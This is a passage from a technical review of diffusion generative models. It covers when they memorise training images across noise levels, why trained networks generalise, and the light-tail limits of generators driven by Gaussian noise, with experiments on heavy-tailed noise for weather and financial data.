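The formula assumes a perfect denoiser, Gaussian clusters with equal variance in all directions, and a number of images that grows exponentially with d, in the limit where d goes to infinity. The derivation uses methods from the physics of glasses and is not fully rigorous. For other data, the same argument applies with the entropy of the noisy data in place of the Gaussian volume.

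Biroli and colleagues tested this general version on networks trained on 2,000 ImageNet pictures or 200 pictures from another collection. They stopped the sampler at some noise level, made two copies of the sample and let each continue with its own fresh noise. Below a certain noise level, the two copies nearly always ended at the same training image, and the entropy calculation predicted that level well. The datasets had to be small because networks trained on more images could no longer approximate the ideal denoiser, so the test supports the theory for networks that do approximate it.

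If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, fewer images are needed to lower the threshold, but the number is still unrealistically large. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) finds that it grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface rather than with d. If the same total variance lies in 30 directions, the formula gives a threshold of 4.9 for 50,000 images, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 10^51 images.

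### Weight concentration and shell coverage

A trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) use two quantities to investigate at which noise levels the approximation is close enough for the network to memorise training images.

The first is *weight concentration*, the average size of the largest weight when z is a noisy training image. They use the weight ratio above to prove that if σ is below g/b, where g is the distance to the nearest other image, then one image has at least 95% of the weight with probability at least 95%. The constant b depends only weakly on the number of images and is about 9.8 for 1,000. On a 1,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, this guarantee holds up to σ = 2.25 on average, close to the noise level at which the measured weight concentration is 0.95. Their bound in the other direction is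 much looser.

The second quantity is *shell coverage*, the probability that a noisy test image lies in the shell of at least one training image. Nearly all training inputs lie in these shells, so the loss hardly constrains the network elsewhere. Dodson and colleagues set the shell's inner and outer radii using the inequalities of Laurent and Massart with x = 5, which gives 53.1σ and 57.7σ for CIFAR-10.

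The two quantities divide the noise levels into three ranges:

- At low noise, one weight dominates but coverage is low. The ideal denoiser returns the nearest training image, but the network receives almost no training examples near a noisy test image. Below σ = 0.2 the CIFAR-10 shells don't even touch, and infinitely many denoisers fit the training data equally well.
- At high noise, coverage is high but the weight is spread over many images. The ideal denoiser is close to a linear function of z that depends only on the mean and covariance of the data.
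- At medium noise, both quantities change quickly. Dodson and colleagues call the part where both are high the danger zone, because the network has training examples in the right places and they teach it to return single images.

For 1,000 images, the guarantee up to σ = 2.25 implies a nearest neighbour at a distance of about 22. A noisy test image stays within the outer radius of a training image's shell as long as that distance is below about 16σ, so σ must be above about 1.4. We therefore estimate that the danger zone runs from about σ = 1.4 to 2.25.

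The lower edge depends on the shell's thickness. With x = 1, the shell still contains about 85% of the noise, but the edge moves up to 2.1 and the zone almost disappears. Coverage also has the same weakness as a length penalty on the starting noise. With a gap of 22 and σ = 2, a noisy test image is displaced from the training image by about 11σ along the line between them, whereas real noise has a component of about σ in that direction. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that the network was trained on similar inputs.

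### Measuring memorisation at each noise level

The experiments don't depend on that explanation. Dodson and colleagues trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and another on only 1,000, and compared both with the ideal denoiser for the same 1,000 images. They counted a generated picture as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this measure, 92.2% of the pictures from the 1,000-image network were memorised, while none from the 50,000-image network were.

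To measure memorisation at a single noise level, they added noise to test images, ran the denoiser once and applied the same criterion to the output. The ideal denoiser returned copies of training images nearly 100% of the time below σ = 0.3. The network trained on 1,000 images returned copies most often between σ = 1.1 and 5.3, with a peak of about 26%, and almost never at very low noise. The network trained on 50,000 images never returned a copy.

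They then generated pictures with one network but switched to the other for part of the run.

| Main network | Noise levels handled by the other network | Memorised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | none | 92.2% |
| 1,000 images | above 8.4 | 93.0% |
| 1,000 images | 0.14 to 8.4 | 0.0% |
| 1,000 images | below 0.14 | 91.0% |
| 50,000 images | none | 0.0% |
| 50,000 images | above 8.4 | 0.0% |
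| 50,000 images | 0.14 to 8.4 | 92.2% |
| 50,000 images | below 0.14 | 0.0% |

The middle range of noise levels alone determines whether the result is a copy. That range is wide, however, and the paper's appendix gives different bounds for it, 0.06 to 5.3. Switching networks only in the danger zone had a partial effect. The low-noise result is less informative than it looks, because by σ = 0.14 the picture is nearly finished and neither network can change it much.

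Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, also found that the gap between training and validation error appears at intermediate noise levels. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeatedly adds noise to a training image and removes it. Its theory predicts that this process reliably recovers the image when the noise is small relative to the image's distance from other training images, as expected from the weight ratio.

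### Leaving noise levels out of training

If memorisation forms at medium noise, one remedy is to skip those noise levels in training. Dodson and colleagues tried this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, for which the weight and coverage curves cross at about σ = 1.9. A standard model copied training images 78.8% of the time and had an FID of 3.72. Omitting all noise levels from 1 to 5 reduced copying to 0.7% and improved the FID to 2.35. An earlier method, which adds a second class of pure noise images to the training set, had a copying rate of 9.0% and an FID of 2.58. The sampler still passes through the omitted levels, so the network has to extrapolate from its training on either side.

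They also trained on 1,024 greyscale faces from CelebA, where the danger zone is roughly σ = 0.55 to 1.3. The standard model copied 75% of the time. Leaving out the whole zone and a margin on both sides reduced this to 9%. Leaving out a narrower band at the zone's lower end, where the weight is most concentrated, reduced it to 43%. Some gaps reduced copying but worsened FID, and those in the middle gave the best balance. All nine gaps they tried were in or next to the danger zone, so the experiment doesn't show what an equally wide gap elsewhere would do.

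### Why trained networks generalise

Concentration of measure describes the ideal denoiser, but it does not by itself predict what a trained network memorises. The network trained on the larger dataset of 50,000 images copied nothing, although that dataset has a danger zone too. A bound that Dodson and colleagues computed for all 50,000 images implies that at σ = 1.5 the ideal denoiser still gives one image at least 99% of the weight at least 94% of the time, and coverage can only rise as training images are added.

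Direct comparisons also show that trained networks depart from the ideal denoiser. Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, compared the scores of trained networks with the score of a single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance as the training data. Above σ of about 1, the Gaussian accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' scores. This is weak evidence of a close match, because most of a score is just the noise, and at σ = 1 the remaining 1% is enough to make the denoised images visibly different. The result at lower noise is more informative, because there the Gaussian matched the networks far better than the exact score of the training set did.

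Researchers have proposed three main reasons for this departure, and they are compatible with each other.

A network with too few parameters can't represent a function that singles out every training image. More images require more parameters, so each network has a dataset size above which it cannot memorise, however long it trains. Limited capacity can't fully explain why networks generalise, since many that do are large enough to memorise their data.

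**Architecture.** Many image networks rely mainly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) studies an idealised denoiser that estimates each pixel using only the patch around it, by inferring which training image the patch came from. Such a model memorises when the patch carries more than log n nats of information about the original image. For Gaussian data and a patch as large as the whole image, this threshold is the same as that of Biroli and colleagues.

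A denoiser that works on small patches is much less likely to recall a training image. If we treat colour values as independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.5, a whole CIFAR-10 image at σ = 1 carries 343 nats, far more than the 10.8 needed to identify one of 50,000 training images (log 50,000). A 5 by 5 pixel patch carries 8.4, so it is compatible with many of them. Real pixels are correlated, so the true figures are lower. Different parts of the picture can also draw on different training images, and the result need not resemble any one of them. As the noise falls, each pixel carries more information, and the patches must shrink to avoid memorisation.

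On four image datasets, this idealised model predicted the individual images that trained networks generated from given noise, with an r² of about 0.9 when the networks had made 10 to 30 passes through the data. The agreement slowly declined with further training, so locality describes what networks learn early in training better than what they have learned by the end.

*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found that networks learn to generate good images first and start copying training images much later. The experiments trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of faces. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so the interval between the two grows with the dataset.

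With 1,024 training faces, copying is predicted to begin at about 307,000 steps. The network copied nothing at 190,000 steps, but at 1.62 million steps 47.2% of the images it generated were copies. With 32,768 faces, the predicted start is 9.8 million steps, and after 11 million steps the error on test images was still close to the error on training images.

Repetition does not explain when copying begins. At 512 images per step, 300 steps per training image amounts to showing the network each image about 150,000 times before copying begins, whatever the size of the dataset. To test whether this repetition was the cause, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 faces and used every face at every step. If it were, copying would have begun at the same step for all of them, but the onset was still proportional to the number of faces.

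Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the ideal denoiser at low noise. It has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces, and sharp changes between one training image and the next. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. They confirmed the two timescales mathematically in a simplified network with fixed random weights in its first layer, trained on Gaussian data. The time to learn the general structure doesn't depend on n, while the time to fit individual examples grows in proportion to n when the network has many more parameters than it needs.

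In these experiments the networks began to overfit, as shown by rising test error, well before the first copies appeared. For this reason, *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) treats overfitting the training objective and memorising the samples as separate phenomena. Bonnaire and colleagues also measured the rise in test error at a noise level of about 0.14, well below the danger zone that Dodson and colleagues found for similar face images, so overfitting is not confined to that zone.

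Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, repeated the test on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and again found that the training time before copying begins is proportional to the size of the dataset. Larger networks began to copy sooner but also produced better images before they did, so the ratio of parameters to data doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Throughout training, the FID was nearly the same whether they compared the generated images with training images or with test images, even as the network began to copy, so a good FID isn't evidence that a model generates anything new.

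Marion and Wu think the absence of memorisation in large models is mostly explained, because training stops long before memorisation is predicted to begin. They think the more important open question is what a network learns before that point. The predicted onset is a property of a whole dataset and can't be used to tell which images a model will copy. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, both trained on very large datasets, reproduced some of their training images.

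## Distributions that a Gaussian-driven generator cannot produce

The general concentration theorem limits what a generator can make from Gaussian noise. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from the noise to the finished output, and take a measurement of the output that changes no faster than the output itself, such as its length, its distance from a given picture, or its component along a fixed unit vector. As a function of the noise, this measurement also has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so the theorem gives

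P(|measurement − its mean| ≥ a) ≤ 2·exp(−a²/(2L²)).

The measurement's standard deviation is at most L, whatever the number of dimensions.

With L = 1, the chance that a measurement lands ten or more units from its mean is at most 2e^(−50), or about 4 × 10^(−22). A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, looks like a bell curve near the centre, but its probability of exceeding a large value r falls only as r^(−3). It produces a value ten or more units from its mean about once in 2,400 draws. A dataset of 50,000 draws would contain about 21 such values, while 50,000 measurements of the generator's output would almost certainly contain none.

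A larger L pushes the failure further out. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, derive a sharper inequality from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the measurement has density f(a) at a, and a standard normal number exceeds z as often as the measurement exceeds a, then

L ≥ φ(z)/f(a),

where φ is the standard normal density. About one in 50,000 draws from the Student-t distribution is more than 28 units from the mean. Matching the distribution that far out requires an L of about 41, and for a single variable 41 is also enough. At 100 units the requirement is about 175, and it keeps growing. No finite L reproduces the whole tail, but a moderate one can reproduce the part that a dataset shows.

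### Neural networks have light tails

*Copula & Marginal Flows* (2019) derived an upper bound on the tails of Lipschitz generative networks. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, extend the argument to several kinds of generator, including the decoder of a variational autoencoder and the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. An ordinary feed-forward network with finite weights always has a finite Lipschitz constant, so its output has light tails. Tam and Dunson's bound also includes a factor of the output dimension, which can be avoided because the output's component along a unit vector never changes faster than the output itself.

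For diffusion samplers that add fresh noise as they run, Tam and Dunson join the starting noise and all the later noise into one long Gaussian vector. The finished sample is a fixed function of that vector, whose enormous dimension doesn't matter because the theorem is dimension-free. The Lipschitz constant of the whole run is at most the product of the constants of the steps, which can be huge. If each of 1,000 steps stretches distances by 1%, the product is about 21,000.

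They conclude that neither more data nor a larger network can overcome the limitation. This is right about the far tail, but a larger network can have a larger Lipschitz constant L, and the generator may then fail only at values well beyond any in the data. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the self-attention layers in many image generators, which have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

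Tam and Dunson trained GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. The models reproduced the centre well but generated no outliers. They also trained a GAN on 4,096 daily returns of the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones from 2008 to 2024. This GAN captured the correlation between the two indices but produced returns that were much more concentrated than the real ones.

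These results agree with the theory, but they don't show that the Lipschitz limit was the cause, since Tam and Dunson didn't measure L. The largest of 10,000 Cauchy values is typically in the thousands, and matching the tail that far out would require an L of about 26,000. Training on such data is difficult anyway, and their variational autoencoder never converged on it.

### Separate classes require a large constant

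The same inequality also applies to the space between clusters. Suppose the data form two equally common Gaussian clusters with spread s, whose centres are a distance g apart. Halfway between them the density is very low, yet half the probability lies on either side. Salmona and colleagues show that a generator can reproduce this exactly only if

L ≥ s·exp(g²/(8s²)).

With s = 1, the minimum L is 7.4 for clusters 4 units apart, about 270,000 for 10 units and 5 × 10^21 for 20 units. If nothing lies between the clusters, no finite L is enough.

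A good approximation requires much less. The generator has to stretch some layer of the noise across the gap, but that layer can be as thin as g/L, and it then holds about 0.4·g/L of the probability. With a gap of 20 and an L of 1,000, about 0.8% of samples land between the clusters, and with an L of a million, fewer than one in 100,000 do.

Salmona and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 50,000 numbers drawn from two clusters centred at −10 and 10. The variational autoencoder put many samples in the gap, and the GAN lost parts of the clusters. As the clusters moved apart, the measured L of both networks was soon far below the required minimum. Capping a GAN's L at 1 made it concentrate on one cluster. With target values of 5, 15 and 25, it began to generate both clusters, but training became less stable.

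The diffusion model reproduced both clusters, although its network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's. This is probably because the sampler calls the network many times, so the whole run can stretch distances far more than a single call can. In a flow matching model, a velocity field with Lipschitz constant L_v can increase the distance between two nearby starting points by a factor of up to e^(L_v), which is about 22,000 for L_v = 10. On noisy copies of two handwritten digits, the diffusion model kept the two groups apart but generated them in the wrong proportions.

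For large image generators, researchers can only estimate the constant. *Conditioning Matters* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for the velocity field of a text-to-image model using power iteration, which searches for the direction in which a small change to the input has the largest effect. The true constant may be larger, because the method tests only the points that the search visits. More detailed prompts consistently lowered the estimate, as one would expect if a precise prompt leaves the model fewer distinct kinds of picture to separate.

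### When every sampling step contracts

A group of researchers interested in classifiers trained on generated images started from a much stronger assumption, that no sampling step increases the distance between two samples. They use a property called *approximate concentration*. A random vector x has it if every measurement f with Lipschitz constant L_f satisfies

P(|f(x) − its mean| > a) ≤ C·exp(−a²/(w²L_f²)) + c·e^(−c′d),

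where w sets the width and C, c and c′ are constants. The last term allows for failures that are exponentially rare in the dimension. The starting noise has this property, and each contracting step preserves it at the cost of another small failure probability. The result therefore holds as long as the number of steps grows more slowly than that probability shrinks with d. In practice this is no restriction, since their sampler takes 256 steps.

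The contraction assumption is much harder to justify. They support it by showing that samples get shorter during sampling and that two independent samples end up much closer together than they started. Both must happen with any model that produces images, because at their starting noise level of 80, with d = 12,288, a sample has a length of about 8,900, while an image with colour values between −1 and 1 can't be longer than 111. Neither result shows that the map is a contraction, because its Lipschitz constant depends on what happens to nearby samples.

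Nearby samples can separate quickly. Midway between two equally likely images that are 10 apart, the ideal denoiser at σ = 1 magnifies small differences along the line between them by a factor of 25, so a deterministic step from σ = 1 to 0.85 multiplies those differences by 0.85 + 0.15 × 25 = 4.6. *On the Asymptotic Mean Square Error Optimality of Diffusion Models* (2024) provides some contrary evidence, reporting constants below one for every step but the last under a linear noise schedule. But if all steps contract, the model can't separate distinct classes well unless it starts from very strong noise.

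The theorem has two further problems. First, it only requires the steps to contract with high probability, which doesn't guarantee concentration. A function that jumps from −1,000 to 1,000 within a layer of probability e^(−d) is flat outside that layer, but its values don't concentrate. Second, the stated bound leaves out the starting noise level. If the noise begins at σ = 80 and every step contracts, the width is 80 rather than 1. For 64 by 64 colour images, that width allows the average colour value to have a standard deviation of 0.72, which hardly restricts a number between −1 and 1.

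### Generated images and matched Gaussians

The same researchers' experiment is more informative than the theorem. They used a class-conditional EDM model to generate 10,240 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each of 20 ImageNet classes. For each class, they drew samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. They trained linear classifiers on each kind of data, with between 128 and 4,096 examples per class, and tested them on held-out examples of the same kind.

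The test accuracies matched over the whole range and for several choices of classes. This is called *Gaussian universality* because the error depends only on the means and covariances of the data. Later versions of the work have a new title and present this match first, rather than concentration.

A linear classifier uses only weighted sums of thousands of colour values, and such sums can be nearly Gaussian even when the images aren't, so the match doesn't show that the images are Gaussian. The concentration result doesn't explain the match either, because existing universality theorems require the data to vary by a minimum amount in every direction, and the variances of generated images fall steadily towards zero. The researchers don't resolve this problem. Their main comparison also leaves out real photographs, which might match their Gaussians equally well, so the result isn't evidence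 that generation makes images more Gaussian.

### Where the tails matter

Light tails are hardly a limitation for ordinary images, because colour values lie between fixed limits and any bounded quantity satisfies a Gaussian-type tail bound. A photograph can be rare because of its subject, but the tail bound doesn't address how often the model generates each kind of picture.

In rainfall, share prices and wildfire sizes, a few extreme values can be many times larger than typical ones and cause most of the damage. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026), for example, is aimed at financial risk, insurance and climate extremes.

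One remedy is to start from noise that already has heavy tails. Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, use Student-t noise, which they obtain by dividing a Gaussian vector by a random number:

noise = σε/√κ, where κ is the average of ν squared standard normal numbers.

A smaller ν gives heavier tails, and a very large ν makes the distribution almost Gaussian. Training still minimises the squared error of the denoised estimate, and the deterministic sampler keeps the same form, so converting an existing program takes only a few lines of code.

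All coordinates share the same κ, so the length of the noise no longer concentrates. With ν = 3 and d = 3,072, the middle 90% of lengths run from about 34 to 162, instead of staying close to 55. The thin shell on which Gaussian noise lies probably isn't why Gaussian models miss extremes, although Pandey and colleagues suggest it is. The component of Gaussian noise along a fixed direction has the same light tails in one dimension as in a million, and Tam and Dunson's models missed the outliers even in two-dimensional data.

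They tested the method on the archive of HRRR, a high-resolution American weather model. The task was to predict the next hour's liquid water in a column of air and vertical wind speed. In the table, CRPS measures the error of the whole predicted distribution, and the tail mismatch compares the extremes of generated and real values. Lower is better for every column except the spread ratio, which should be 1.

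| Quantity and noise | CRPS | Root-mean-square error | Spread ratio | Tail mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water, Gaussian | 1.696 | 4.473 | 0.203 | 0.715 |
| Liquid water, ν = 5 | 1.609 | 4.361 | 0.305 | 0.665 |
| Liquid water, ν = 3 | 1.649 | 4.526 | 0.255 | 0.419 |
| Vertical wind, Gaussian | 0.304 | 0.664 | 0.865 | 0.345 |
| Vertical wind, ν = 5 | 0.301 | 0.674 | 0.901 | 0.323 |
| Vertical wind, ν = 3 | 0.295 | 0.734 | 1.045 | 0.111 |

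The heaviest noise matches the extremes much better, but it has the largest root-mean-square error for both quantities. CRPS improves by only a few percent. For liquid water, every model still greatly underestimates the uncertainty.

Since the best ν depends on the quantity, later methods make the noise easier to adapt. *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) learns the noise distribution from the data. On 100,000 samples of HRRR precipitation, with the same 35-million-parameter network for each type of noise, learned noise matched the tails best, followed by Student-t noise, and Gaussian noise did much worse than either. Yang, Wang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks*, treat heavy-tailed noise as Gaussian noise with a random scale, which covers Student-t noise and several other families. They report better results than Gaussian flow matching on weather fields and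 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are much rarer than others.

### Whether heavy-tailed noise helps

In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) dispute that matching the noise's tails to the data's generally improves generation. They compared two heavy-tailed methods, Student-t noise and DLPM, with three Gaussian models on data that included synthetic heavy-tailed vectors, HRRR precipitation, wildfire sizes and CIFAR-100 images with unequal class sizes.

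Neither heavy-tailed method was consistently better than the Gaussian models. On the synthetic data, with 150 dimensions and 25,000 training examples, the Gaussian models were better at matching even the most extreme 0.01% of values. This is possible because light tails rule out a match only beyond some distance, which depends on L. On precipitation data from the eastern region, DLPM recovered the tails much better than it had on the synthetic data.

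A model can score well on tails without having learned the structure of the data. Cherkaoui and colleagues set the network's parameters to zero but kept the heavy-tailed noise and the sampler. On the synthetic data, this untrained version matched the tails almost as well as the trained Student-t model, but it failed to reproduce the data's structure. Most of the apparent success on tails therefore came from the noise. For wildfire sizes, which are single numbers, training clearly improved both heavy-tailed methods. This suggests that a shortage of data was part of the problem in 150 dimensions.

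On the CIFAR-100 images, the best Gaussian model generated 56% of the expected share of rare classes, and Gaussian flow matching generated 21%. The heavy-tailed models DLPM and Student-t generated 11% and 6%. This test concerns rare classes rather than extreme values, so the Lipschitz limit doesn't predict its outcome. The networks were small, with only two transformer layers for images, and Cherkaoui and colleagues trained each final model once. The result still conflicts with the idea that heavy-tailed noise helps with rare classes, although Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 support that idea.

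Cherkaoui and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In their bound for DLPM, the error from starting with pure noise shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the training error grows in proportion to the number of steps. In their bound for a Gaussian model, the starting error shrinks more slowly and the training error doesn't build up in this way. They acknowledge that DLPM's starting error falls faster because of how DLPM shrinks the data during noising, not because of its heavy tails. The bounds therefore compare two particular designs and don't establish which kind of noise is better. *Flow Matching from Non-Gaussian Sources* (November 2026) still described the effects of noise choice on training and sampling as under debate.
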